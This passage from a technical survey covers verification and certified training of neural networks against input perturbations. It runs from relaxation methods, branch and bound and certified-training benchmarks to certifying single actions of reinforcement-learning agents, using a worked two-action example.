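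For λ between 0 and 1, the smallest value of ReLU(y) − λy is 0, which leaves 2λs₁ − 1.5. At radius 0.6 the bound is therefore 0.8λ − 1.5. It is −1.5 for λ = 0, −1.1 for λ = ½ and −0.7 for λ = 1, so λ has the same effect here as the slope α in CROWN. For λ = 2 the bound is still valid, but its value of −4.3 is useless.

The bound is a concave function of the multipliers, so a simple ascent method cannot get stuck at a poor local optimum. One can stop the method at any time and keep the best bound so far. In their image experiments, Dvijotham and colleagues allowed the method 300 seconds for each pair of an image and a rival label.

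For ReLU networks, the best multipliers give the same bound as the triangle programme with the same l and u, so the method is more general but no tighter. It works for any activation function whose one-dimensional problem is solvable, and for any perturbation set over which a linear function is easy to optimise. One such set allows at most k coordinates to change, which could model a few faulty sensors. In one experiment, a classifier made a daily prediction about a software project's activity. The bounds showed which predictions an adversary could cause each day, and dynamic programming then gave an upper limit on how often the prediction could switch over the whole period.

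### The convex relaxation barrier

The methods so far relax each ReLU separately. Salman and colleagues proved that no such method can give tighter bounds than the triangle programme does once further linear programmes have tightened l and u for every neuron. They call this limit the convex relaxation barrier, and showed that the dual of the original problem reaches the same limit.

In the example network, the triangle relaxation cannot prove that action B is safe at radius 0.6, although it is. At the observation (0, 0) both hidden units are 0 and the agent picks action B, with a margin of 1.5 − h₁ − h₂ = 1.5. At radius 0.6, the inputs of both ReLUs lie between −1.2 and 1.2, and the top edge of each triangle is h ≤ y/2 + 0.6. Adding the two edges gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ s₁ + 1.2 ≤ 1.8, so the margin is at least −0.3. The programme reaches this value at (0.6, 0), where the triangles allow both units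 to be 0.9 although each is really 0.6. The true maximum of h₁ + h₂ in this perturbation set is 1.2, so the true smallest margin is 0.3. α-CROWN also gives −0.3, because the hidden units have negative coefficients in the margin and its adjustable lower lines are therefore not used.

Salman and colleagues used more than 22 years of processor time to measure this loss on image classifiers. One classifier had two hidden layers of 100 units and had been trained on PGD attacks. At ε = 0.1, PGD caused errors on 15.9% of the test digits. A fast bound similar to CROWN left 71.3% unverified, and the best possible triangle programme still left 61.6%. They also ran an exact method, mixed-integer programming (MIP), which represents the state of each unstable ReLU by a variable that must be 0 or 1. With an hour per problem, it showed that the true error was at most 34.4%. The triangle relaxation therefore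 failed to verify at least 27% of the test digits even though the network was robust and correct on them.

The gap between the triangle programme's bound and the exact error depends heavily on training. For the same architecture trained with a loss based on convex relaxations, the exact error at ε = 0.1 was 14.5% and the triangle programme gave a bound of 17.2%.

### Relaxing more than one value at a time

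Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, got past the barrier while still treating one ReLU at a time. They relax the ReLU together with the affine function that feeds it, so the bound on h can depend on each of the neuron's inputs separately instead of only on their weighted sum y. For action B, this gives two upper bounds on each hidden unit:

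- h₁ ≤ s₁ + 0.6 and h₁ ≤ s₂ + 0.6
- h₂ ≤ s₁ + 0.6 and h₂ ≤ 0.6 − s₂

The top edge of the triangle is the average of the two bounds in each line. Adding the second bounds on h₁ and h₂ gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1.2, which yields the exact margin of 0.3.

The number of these inequalities can grow exponentially with the number of inputs to a neuron. But Tjandraatmadja and colleagues found an algorithm that picks out the most violated one in time proportional to the number of inputs, so a solver can add them only as needed.

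Multi-neuron relaxations instead treat small groups of ReLUs together. If h₁ and h₂ are in the same group, the relaxation can include h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1.2 directly. The number of possible groups grows quickly with the width of the layer, and the computation for each group grows quickly with its size. Mao, Zhang and Vechev proved that such relaxations remain inexact on some networks.

Semidefinite relaxations link all the neurons through their products. The conditions h ≥ 0, h ≥ y and h(h − y) = 0 describe a ReLU exactly. The third contains products, so the relaxation introduces a variable for the product of each pair of values. It then requires the matrix of these variables to be positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues, as is true of any matrix of actual products. For action B, the bound is 1.5 − 0.6(1 + √2), or about 0.05, which is enough to certify the action. Salman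 and colleagues point out that the triangle relaxation can still be tighter, for example when each layer has a single neuron.

A semidefinite relaxation uses a matrix with a row and a column for every neuron, so solving it takes a great deal of computation. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2021) reports that SDP-FO, a semidefinite verifier that runs on GPUs, took two to three hours to check a single property and 5,400 GPU hours to check 200 images against all ten labels.

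### Branch and bound

A ReLU is linear once its state is known, so a verifier can remove the remaining slack by splitting the problem. It picks an unstable ReLU and treats y ≥ 0 and y < 0 as separate cases. If the lower bound in a case is positive, that case is verified. Otherwise, the verifier splits it again on another ReLU.

For action B at radius 0.6, the verifier first splits on h₁. If h₁ is off, the margin is 1.5 − h₂, which is at least 0.3. If h₁ is on, the triangle relaxation for h₂ still allows h₁ + h₂ to reach 1.8, so the lower bound on the margin is −0.3 and the verifier splits on h₂. The margin is then 1.5 − (s₁ + s₂) if h₂ is off and 1.5 − 2s₁ if h₂ is on. Both margins are at least 0.3, so three cases are enough to certify the action.

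A verifier can also split the perturbation set into smaller boxes. This can work for a policy that observes only a few numbers, but the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of coordinates, so splitting on ReLUs is usually better for images.

A weakness of CROWN in this procedure is that it can fix the state of a ReLU without excluding the observations that contradict that state. For action A at radius 0.6 around (1, 0), the margin when h₁ is off is h₂ − 1.5, and slope 1 gives the bound s₁ − s₂ − 1.5. The minimum of this bound over the whole box is −1.7, at (0.4, 0.6). But s₁ + s₂ is 1 at that point, so h₁ is on and the point belongs to the other case.

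β-CROWN, the method of Wang and colleagues, corrects this with another multiplier. It adds β(s₁ + s₂) to the bound, where β ≥ 0. Since s₁ + s₂ is negative whenever h₁ is off, the added term can only lower the bound within this case, and the bound stays valid. With β = 1 the bound becomes 2s₁ − 1.5, which is at least −0.7. The verifier adjusts the β values by gradient ascent along with the slopes.

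The same terms detect cases that contain no observations. In the example, h₁ and h₂ can both be off only if s₁ is negative, but s₁ is at least 0.4 throughout the box. Plain CROWN gives this empty case a margin of −1.5, and no ReLU is left to split. Xu and colleagues proved that branch and bound with CROWN alone is incomplete for this reason, and their verifier uses a linear programming solver to find empty cases. In β-CROWN, giving both ReLUs the same β produces the bound −1.5 + 2βs₁, which is at least −1.5 + 0.8β. This bound grows without limit as β increases, which proves the case is empty. Wang and colleagues showed that branch and bound with β-CROWN is sound and complete for ReLU networks.

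Verification can be faster with many quickly computed bounds than with a few tight ones. On 100 properties of a small image classifier, a verifier that solved a linear programme for each case took 2,368 seconds on average, examined about 1,000 cases per property and ran out of time on 36% of the properties. With the same rule for choosing splits, β-CROWN took 226 seconds, examined about 510,000 cases and ran out of time on 6%. Much of the gain comes from the GPU, which can process many cases at once.

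Splitting also verified more images than the tighter relaxations did. On a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, CROWN verified 15.8% of 1,000 images. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues' linear programming method verified 43.6%, and PRIMA, a multi-neuron method, verified 59.8% in an average of 42 seconds per image. β-CROWN, which uses splitting, verified 72.7% in 7 seconds per image. Attacks showed that no sound verifier could exceed 73.2%. On another digit network, the semidefinite verifier verified 43.4% in more than 20 hours per image, and β-CROWN verified 70.5% in 21 seconds.

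Many policy networks use tanh instead of ReLU, and some contain LSTM layers, which carry a memory from step to step and multiply neuron values together. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extends branch and bound to such networks with a system called GenBaB. Smooth curves have no obvious splitting point like the ReLU's at 0, so GenBaB computes good ones in advance and looks them up in a table during verification. It chooses them by minimising the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two sides of the split. On a network with four layers of 100 sine units, GenBaB raised the share of verified cases from 4% to 60%. Splitting reduces the relaxation error but can't eliminate it, because no finite number of splits makes a smooth curve exactly linear.

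Recent verifiers combine most of these ideas. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, starts from linear bound propagation, optimises the slopes, and then splits with β-CROWN and GenBaB. The tool also adds cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that every real computation satisfies but some relaxed ones violate. The inequality h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1.2 is a cutting plane for action B. BICCOS, a component of the tool, derives cutting planes from cases the verifier has already settled, and the rest of the search can reuse these planes. For small networks, the tool can also switch to mixed-integer programming, using α-CROWN to compute l and u.

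### The methods compared

The table gives each method's bound on the margin of action B at radius 0.6, where the true value is 0.3.

| Method | Tightness | Bound for B | Cost | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | Usually the loosest | −0.9 | About two forward passes | No |
| Zonotopes | Keep linear links between neurons | −0.3 | Similar to CROWN | No |
| CROWN | Usually tighter than zonotopes | −0.3 | Grows as m²n³, often seconds | No |
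| α-CROWN | Can beat a triangle programme with fixed l and u | −0.3 | One round of bounds per gradient step | No |
| Lagrangian dual | Approaches the triangle programme | −0.3 | Can stop at any time | No |
| Triangle programme | The barrier, if l and u are also optimal | −0.3 | One linear programme per rival action, plus two per neuron for optimal l and u | No |
| ReLU relaxed with all its inputs | Beyond the barrier | 0.3 | About a minute to an hour per image | No |
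| Multi-neuron relaxation | Beyond the barrier | 0.3 | Seconds to minutes per image | No |
| Semidefinite relaxation | Often beyond the barrier | 0.05 | Hours per property | No |
| Branch and bound with β-CROWN | Exact if it finishes | 0.3 | Often seconds, exponential at worst | Yes, for ReLU networks |
| Mixed-integer programming | Exact if it finishes | 0.3 | Practical for small networks, exponential at worst | Yes, for ReLU networks |

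The order of the rows is only a rough guide. With badly matched slopes, CROWN gave a looser bound for action A (−1.7) than IBP did (−1.5). Some verifiers therefore compute both bounds for each neuron and keep the tighter one, which is sound because the true value satisfies both.

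## Training networks so that their bounds are tight

The methods described so far try to tighten the bounds on a fixed network. Verified training, often called certified training, instead changes the network while keeping the bounding method fixed. Each training step computes guaranteed bounds and adjusts the weights to improve them. Gowal and colleagues showed in 2018 that plain interval bounds are good enough for this, because training a network on its own IBP bounds makes those bounds nearly exact. They worked with image classifiers, which resemble Q-networks but output one score per label instead of one per action.

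### The loss

A classifier's raw scores are known as logits. Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for logits z and correct label y is

ℓ(z, y) = log(1 + Σ exp(zᵢ − z_y)),

where the sum runs over the wrong labels i. The loss depends only on the margins z_y − zᵢ and falls when any of them grows. If we replace every margin with a lower bound, the result is therefore an upper bound on the loss anywhere in the perturbation set.

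Gowal and colleagues build this upper bound from worst-case logits, ẑ. The correct label gets the lower end of its interval and every other label gets the upper end. (With elision, the bounds on the margins go into the formula directly.) The training loss is

L = κ · L_fit + (1 − κ) · L_spec,

where L_fit = ℓ(z, y) is the ordinary loss on the unperturbed image, L_spec = ℓ(ẑ, y) is the loss on the worst-case logits, and κ is a weight between 0 and 1. At ε = 0 the two terms are equal and training is ordinary. IBP consists of simple arithmetic on the weights, so gradient descent can minimise L_spec in the same way as any other loss.

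### How training tightens the bounds

The two-action network shows why this loss makes bounds tighter. Treat action A as the correct answer at the observation (1, 0), with ε = 0.2, and give s₂ an adjustable weight w:

h₁ = ReLU(s₁ + w·s₂) and h₂ = ReLU(s₁ − w·s₂).

The original network has w = 1. While both units are active, the margin is h₁ + h₂ − 1.5 = 2s₁ − 1.5 for any w, so its true worst case is always 0.1. But the IBP bound with elision, 0.5 − 2ε(1 + |w|), depends on w. It rises from −0.3 at w = 1 to the exact value, 0.1, at w = 0. Over the same range, L_spec falls from 0.85 to 0.64, while L_fit stays at 0.47.

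Ordinary training would not change w here, because the loss at (1, 0) does not depend on it. Adversarial training, which minimises the loss on perturbed inputs found by PGD, would not change w either, because the loss at the worst observation does not depend on it. Only the interval bounds produce a gradient that removes the two cancelling paths from s₂.

Setting w = 0 can reduce accuracy, because the network then ignores s₂ everywhere. At the observation (0, 2), the original network prefers action A by 0.5, but the new one prefers action B by 1.5. If A is also the right action there, fitting the training data increases w again, and the final weight is a compromise between accuracy and tight bounds.

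Gowal and colleagues saw signs of the same compromise in real networks. The first-layer filters of their verified classifiers were extremely sparse, with most weights close to zero. They concluded that IBP strongly limits what a network of a given size can compute, so larger networks are often preferable. They also tracked the bounds during training on a toy problem with 13 points in a plane. For inputs near one of these points, the IBP box was at first much larger than the set of outputs the network could produce, but it fitted that set closely after 800 steps.

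### The schedules for ε and κ

The bounds of a large untrained network can be thousands of times too wide, so L_spec is of little use at the full radius. Gowal and colleagues therefore start at ε = 0 and raise it slowly, so that the network can adapt while its bounds are still moderate. Over the same period, they lower κ from 1 to either 0 or 0.5, whichever gives the better result.

Training on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, took 60,000 steps. The first 2,000 were ordinary training, and ε and κ changed linearly over the next 10,000. Training on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, took 100,000 steps, and ε and κ changed over 50,000 of them. The final training radius can exceed the radius at which the network has to be robust. It was 10% larger for CIFAR-10, and the best MNIST network in these experiments for ε = 0.3 was trained at ε = 0.4.

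They trained digit classifiers at ε = 0.4 with some parts of the method left out, to measure how much those parts contribute. The table gives the median verified error over ten runs, computed with IBP alone. The alternative to cross-entropy was a softplus loss, which penalises each wrong label separately.

| Training method | Small network | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε schedule, softplus loss | 30.09% | 20.24% | 18.32% |
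| ε schedule, softplus loss, elision | 26.21% | 19.96% | 18.03% |
| ε schedule, cross-entropy | 25.67% | 18.10% | 16.39% |
| ε schedule, cross-entropy, elision | 24.94% | 18.02% | 16.33% |

The ε schedule matters most. Without it, no network learned anything, and the best accuracy was 11.35%, which a classifier can get by labelling every digit a one. Using cross-entropy instead of softplus lowered the error by about two to four percentage points. Elision helped the small network a good deal and the others very little, probably because a larger network can adapt to looser bounds. Gowal and colleagues did not run the same test for the κ schedule, though they report that it raised accuracy on unperturbed images.

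### Results on images in 2018

*Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*, the conference version of the paper, compares these networks with earlier ones. The lowest verified error fell from 19.32% to 8.05% on MNIST at ε = 0.3, and from 78.22% to 67.96% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Earlier methods did better than IBP in two settings. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, IBP's verified error was 49.98%, against 46.11% for a method by Eric Wong and colleagues that trains on a tighter relaxation. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, IBP's verified error was 37.60% at ε = 0.01, against 37.56% for a training method by Dvijotham and others.

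The digit classifier for ε = 0.3 misclassified only 1.66% of unperturbed images. The CIFAR-10 classifier for 8/255 was provably robust on about a third of the photographs, but it misclassified 50.51% of the unperturbed ones, compared with 16.66% after ordinary training.

Gowal and colleagues checked how tight the bounds had become by verifying the same networks with both IBP and mixed-integer programming. They gave the exact solver ten minutes per image. If it ran out of time, they tried a linear relaxation, and if that also failed, they counted the image as an error.

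| Images | ε | Verified error with IBP | With the exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 2.92% | 2.23% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 4.53% | 4.48% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 8.21% | 8.05% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 15.01% | 14.88% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 55.88% | 49.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 68.44% | 67.96% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 39.35% | 37.60% |

On CIFAR-10, the exact solver verified only 48 more images out of 10,000 than IBP at a radius of 8/255, but 590 more at 2/255. Training at a smaller radius penalizes cancelling paths less, so the network keeps more of them. Mao and colleagues also measured lower tightness in IBP-trained networks at the smaller radius.

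IBP was also much faster than the other methods. On the small digit classifier, one pass through the training data took 3.5 seconds with IBP, 8.5 seconds with adversarial training (seven PGD steps per image), and two minutes with Wong and colleagues' method. Gowal and colleagues could therefore use IBP to train a network with 230,000 hidden units, a size they could not scale Wong's method to.

They also trained a network with 1.8 million hidden units on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, with the images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. At ε = 1/255 its verified error was 93.87%, compared with 99.9% for random guessing. This was the first nontrivial guarantee of its kind on ImageNet, but the network misclassified 84.04% of the unperturbed images, compared with 48.84% for a network trained in the ordinary way.

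### Why looser relaxations often train better

Tighter relaxations often give worse results in training than looser ones, even though they can certify robustness that IBP misses. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) showed this in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* by training the same digit classifier with five relaxations at ε = 0.3. They measured each relaxation's tightness beforehand on an ordinarily trained network, by plotting the share of images certified at each radius and taking the area under the curve.

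| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified after training | Continuous loss | Low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | Yes | Yes |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | No | Yes |
| CROWN on top of IBP bounds | 2.15 | 75.4% | No | No |
| Zonotopes | 3.00 | 69.8% | Yes | No |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | No | No |

hBox uses the IBP rectangle for unstable ReLUs but keeps exact linear relations everywhere else, so it is strictly tighter than IBP. Across six combinations of dataset and network, IBP came first in five.

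The relaxations themselves can't be the cause. If one relaxation is strictly tighter than another, it certifies every image that the looser one certifies, on any network, so the best network for the tighter relaxation is at least as good as the best network for the looser one. Gradient descent must be failing to find that network, and Jovanović and colleagues point to two properties of the loss that could explain why.

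The first is continuity. Suppose a ReLU has input y = x + w, where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is a weight near zero, and the output is ReLU(y) + 1. The smallest possible output is 1, which IBP finds exactly. CROWN chooses the slope of its lower line by comparing the two ends of the interval for y. If w is slightly negative, the slope is 0 and the bound is 1. If w is slightly positive, the slope is 1 and the bound is the minimum of y + 1, which is w and so close to 0. A tiny step in w can therefore cut the bound from 1 to almost 0. A large network has many such jumps, and the gradient before each one does not reflect the drop.

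The second property, sensitivity, is how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. When the first-layer weights move in a straight line, IBP's bounds are piecewise linear. The zonotope relaxation is continuous, but its slope for an unstable ReLU is u/(u − l), and both u and l depend on the weights. Later layers add and multiply these fractions, so the final bound is a ratio of polynomials. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, their degree can reach 60,000 in the worst case. Such a function can have many poor local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

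Jovanović and colleagues tested the effect of continuity more directly by loosening IBP's bounds. They first widened every interval by 1 on each side before each ReLU, and the trained network still reached 80.0% certified accuracy. They then widened the intervals by an amount that varied between 0 and 1 and jumped as the limits moved. These intervals were tighter than the first version's, so training should have improved. Certified accuracy did rise to 81.8% when there were few jumps, but when jumps were a thousand times as frequent, it fell to 57.0% on average and varied widely between runs. This is good evidence that discontinuities can harm training, although it doesn't show how much of the gap between IBP and CROWN they explain.

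The bad properties of tight relaxations are difficult to remove. When Jovanović and colleagues tried to make existing relaxations continuous or less sensitive, their changes often loosened the relaxations or introduced a new kind of jump, and none of the modified relaxations beat IBP. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) instead keeps the tight relaxation and smooths the loss by averaging it over small random changes to the weights, which evens out jumps and small local optima.

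### CROWN-IBP

Gowal and colleagues suggested that tighter but slower relaxations could help early in training, when interval bounds are loosest. Huan Zhang and others, including Gowal, developed this idea into CROWN-IBP. IBP supplies the limits l and u for every hidden neuron, and CROWN then makes a single backward pass from the output (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*). This skips the backward passes for the hidden neurons, which account for most of CROWN's computation. In the two-action example with w = 1, IBP correctly finds that both ReLUs are active at radius 0.2, and the backward pass then gives the exact margin of 0.1.

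As ε grows, a second weight, β, gradually shifts the loss from these bounds to plain IBP bounds. Training starts with the tighter bound and ends with the loss that is easier to optimise. This change appears to be important, since Jovanović and colleagues found that the full method can often outperform IBP, whereas training on the CROWN-IBP bounds throughout gave the 75.4% in the table above.

According to Kaulen and colleagues, Shi and others introduced a special initialisation, a regulariser and batch normalisation for IBP training in 2021. Together, these allowed shorter ε schedules and gave better results.

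### Mixing attacks with bounds

Adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because PGD may miss the worst perturbation. It usually gives accurate networks that are hard to verify. IBP training minimises an upper bound and gives verifiable networks that are less accurate. Most of the best recent methods use a loss between these two bounds.

Such a loss is no longer a guaranteed bound, but it doesn't need to be, because a separate sound verifier produces the certificates after training, usually by branch and bound. The training loss only has to produce a network that the verifier can certify.

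SABR, by Müller and colleagues, computes IBP bounds over a small box instead of the whole perturbation set. It uses PGD to find a damaging input, then places the small box around this input, shifting the box if necessary to keep it inside the set. In the two-action network with w = 1 and ε = 0.2, the worst observations have s₁ = 0.8. A box of radius 0.05 that just reaches them is centred at s₁ = 0.85, where the margin is 0.2. IBP subtracts 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 from this margin, giving a lower bound of 0 over the box. This is much closer to the true worst case of 0.1 than the −0.3 that IBP gives for the full set.

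MTL-IBP, by De Palma and colleagues, is simpler. It takes a weighted average of the two losses:

L = (1 − α) · L_adv + α · L_IBP,

where L_adv is the loss on the input that PGD found and L_IBP is the same as L_spec. In the example, these are 0.644 and 0.854, so α = 0.1 gives 0.665. A close relative, CC-IBP, averages the margins before it computes the loss. With the same α the margin is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.06, and the loss is 0.664.

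De Palma and colleagues call losses like these expressive, because one parameter, α, moves them continuously from pure adversarial training to pure IBP training. The best α can be very small. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, tried values from 0.05 down to 0.0005 in a loss of this type. As α fell, accuracy on clean images kept rising, but certified accuracy (the share of images with a proof of the correct answer) rose at first and then dropped sharply.

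Two methods from 2026 add a teacher, a network of the same architecture that has already gone through adversarial training. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) introduces CC-Dist, in which the new network minimises the CC-IBP loss while also matching the teacher's last hidden layer. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, replaces L_adv in the MTL-IBP formula with a term that trains the new network to give the same label probabilities on the attacked image as the teacher gives on the clean one. The usual L_adv keeps falling as the margin grows, whereas the teacher sets a finite target. If the teacher gives one label a probability of 0.8 and another 0.1, the target margin between them is log 8, or about 2.1.

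### Certified accuracy in 2026

Melis and colleagues compiled the following results. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy. TinyImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 26.77% / 19.82% |
| SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 52.71% / 35.34% | 30.58% / 20.96% |
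| MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 35.97% / 27.73% |
| CC-Dist | 81.55% / 64.60% | 55.13% / 35.52% | 43.78% / 27.88% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% | 40.06% / 28.19% |
| SortNet | 67.72% / 56.94% | 54.84% / 40.39% | 25.69% / 18.18% |

The mixed losses are a clear advance at small radii. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AD-CERT certifies nine percentage points more images than IBP and is 12 points more accurate on clean images. But at 8/255, the best ReLU network certifies only 0.56 points more than well-tuned IBP and less than four points more than Gowal and colleagues' 2018 network.

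SortNet does better at 8/255 because it has a different architecture, whose outputs cannot change by more than the largest change in any input coordinate. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may be fundamentally limited at this radius. On MNIST, AD-CERT already certifies 93.98% of digits at ε = 0.3, so there is little left to gain.

Small differences in the table may reflect tuning more than method. When Melis and colleagues trained CC-Dist themselves, with the same teacher and settings as AD-CERT, it certified 59.80% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, almost five points below De Palma's own result. Kaulen and colleagues criticise comparing methods at a single setting, since each method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. They searched automatically for each method's best trade-offs and often found settings that beat the published ones on both measures, setting a new state of the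 art. In their comparison, SABR was generally best when clean accuracy mattered most, and MTL-IBP was generally best when certified accuracy mattered most. They concluded that recent progress was smaller than it had seemed, especially at larger radii.

Training networks to be verifiable still lowers their ordinary accuracy a lot. On clean CIFAR-10 images, Melis and colleagues' adversarially trained teachers scored 88.67% when trained for perturbations of 2/255 and 73.55% when trained for 8/255, 9 and 20 points more than the AD-CERT networks that learned from them. But a state-of-the-art verifier with 1,000 seconds per image could not verify either teacher on any of the first ten images. De Palma tested similar teachers on the first 500 images and certified 1.2% of them at 2/255 and none at 8/255.

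The loss of clean accuracy is also large on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels. With ε = 1/255, CC-Dist reaches 28.62% clean accuracy, compared with 40.30% for De Palma's adversarially trained teacher. CC-Dist's certified accuracy is 14.12%. Gowal and colleagues' network reaches about 16% clean accuracy and 6% certified accuracy at the same ε.

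## Certifying a single action

Several kinds of guarantee about an agent's decision make sense because actions, unlike a classifier's right-or-wrong labels, can be better or worse by degrees. Analyzing one decision at a time, which Marzari and colleagues call step-wise verification, requires no model of the environment.

### Three guarantees

Let B(x) be the perturbation set around an observation x. If the agent has a short list of actions, one can try to prove that its choice stays the same. When action a has the highest score at x, the condition is

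z_a(x′) − z_b(x′) > 0 for every x′ in B(x) and every rival b.

Linear bounds prove this for action A in the two-action example at ε = 0.2.

A continuous action usually moves a little whenever the observation does, so the guarantee has to limit the size of the movement. Zhang and colleagues, who formalized the adversary on observations, compute a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ for each coordinate of the action. If the policy outputs πᵢ(x) on the original observation, then

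|πᵢ(x′) − πᵢ(x)| ≤ dᵢ = max(uᵢ − πᵢ(x), πᵢ(x) − lᵢ) for every x′ in B(x).

For example, if the policy outputs a torque of 0.3 and the bounds are 0.1 and 0.6, the torque can change by at most 0.3. Zhang and colleagues found that for DDPG agents with ordinary training, even CROWN usually gave a range close to 2, the full width of the action scale from −1 to 1.

A PPO agent samples its action from a normal distribution, so the guarantee has to be about the distribution. If the standard deviations σᵢ are fixed and the perturbation shifts each mean by at most dᵢ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and perturbed distributions is at most the sum of dᵢ²/(2σᵢ²). This divergence is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. With one coordinate, σ = 0.5 and d = 0.1, the bound is 0.02, so the probability of any given set of actions changes by at most 0.1.

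A third guarantee puts a floor under the value of an action. It is a number L_a such that

Q(x′, a) ≥ L_a for every x′ in B(x).

An unchanged choice doesn't imply this. In the example, A remains the best action throughout the perturbation set, but its estimated value can fall from 3 to 2.2.

### The action certification rate

Zhang and colleagues summarise the unchanged-action guarantee with the action certification rate (ACR). They run a Q-network agent for 50 episodes and compute

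ACR = (steps at which every certified margin is positive) / (all steps).

An uncertified action is not necessarily wrong. The bounds may be too loose, as IBP's are for action A at ε = 0.2. A perturbation may also switch the action to one that is just as good. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020) note in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that four of the six actions in the video game Pong have no effect, so a switch among those four would lower the ACR without affecting the game. For this reason, Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, accept overlapping bounds when two actions have similar values. The original action may also not have been the best one, and some of their agents scored slightly higher under attack than without it.

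A certified action can still be a bad one. For example, a policy that always takes the same action has an ACR of 100%, even when that action is a poor choice. The ACR measures how consistent an agent is, so judging how well it performs also requires its reward.

### Acting on the worst case

When a certificate fails, a classifier can flag the image for a person to check, but an agent has to act at every step, even without a certificate. Lütjens, Everett and How (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore use the bounds to choose the action. Their defence, CARRL (certified adversarially robust reinforcement learning), runs on top of an existing Q-network without retraining. The agent receives an observation x̂, which may be wrong, computes L_a for every action over the box around x̂, and takes the action with the highest L_a.

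The bounds come from Fast-Lin, the linear method that preceded CROWN, modified only to give each input coordinate its own radius. A robot's inputs may include angles, speeds and distances, each with a different sensor error. The radius is zero for anything the agent knows exactly.

This rule avoids a possibly bad action if the bounds show that another is safer. Suppose action a is worth at most q somewhere in the box, and another action b has L_b > q. Then L_a ≤ q < L_b, so the agent does not take a.

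The choice can depend on how tight the bounds are. At the observation (1, 0) with ε = 0.2, interval bounds give 1.8 for A and 2.1 for B, so the rule picks B. This is a mistake, because A is better by at least 0.1 everywhere in the box. Both ReLUs are active throughout the box, so Q_A = 3s₁ + s₂ and Q_B = s₁ + s₂ + 1.5. The linear bounds are then 2.2 for A and 2.1 for B, and the rule picks A. Exact minima cannot cause this mistake, since an action that is better everywhere also has the higher minimum. As ε grows from zero, the rule switches from A to B at 0.125 with interval bounds and at 0.25 with linear ones.

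Everett and colleagues added a certificate of how much the agent might be giving up. The value of the best action at the true state exceeds that of the chosen action by at most

(the highest upper bound of any action) − L_a,

where a is the chosen action. For A in the example, this is 3.8 − 2.2 = 1.6, although the real loss is zero. The formula is loose because it compares the highest value at one corner of the box with the lowest value at another. Bounding the difference between the scores directly, as for a margin, would give the correct answer of zero.

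### CARRL in three simulated tasks

In the collision-avoidance task, the agent travels at 1 m/s towards a goal and chooses among 11 heading changes while another agent moves nearby. Its reward is 1 for reaching the goal and -0.25 for a collision. Only the other agent's measured position is subject to error. As Everett and colleagues increased the attack radius to 0.23 m, the plain DQN agent collided more often and received less reward. Raising CARRL's ε reduced collisions and increased the average reward until ε reached about 0.1.

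The guarantee requires ε to be at least as large as the real error, but CARRL sometimes helps even when ε is smaller. In one run shown by Lütjens and colleagues, noise of up to 0.4 m caused the plain agent to hit the other agent, while CARRL with ε = 0.1 avoided it and reached the goal. The true position could lie well outside CARRL's box, so the guarantee did not apply to this run.

In cartpole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole, and earns one point per step up to 200. Lütjens and colleagues found that uniform noise of up to 0.25 on every input cut the plain agent's reward from 199 to 141, and that CARRL with ε = 0.05 raised it to 180. In later experiments by Everett and colleagues, an attack of radius 0.075 cut the reward from 200 to 105, and CARRL with ε = 0.1 restored it to 200.

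In Pong, the adversary moved the ball down by up to 7 pixels in the image. The direction of the shift was known, so an ε of 3 pixels left only four possible ball positions. CARRL ran the Q-network on each one and took the exact minimum, without needing a relaxation. Everett and colleagues ran 50 games for each combination of shift and ε. The average score fell as the shift grew, recovered as ε approached the size of the shift, and fell again when ε was larger.

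The attacks in these experiments were fairly weak. In cartpole and collision avoidance, the adversary took a single gradient step towards an observation that would make the plain Q-network choose its worst action. It did not target CARRL's own rule. An adversary that knew the rule could look for observations at which a poor action has the highest lower bound.

CARRL added little computation on these small networks. One decision took 0.68 milliseconds in cartpole, compared with 0.24 for the plain network, and 1.85 milliseconds in collision avoidance, compared with 0.30.

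### Caution at large radii

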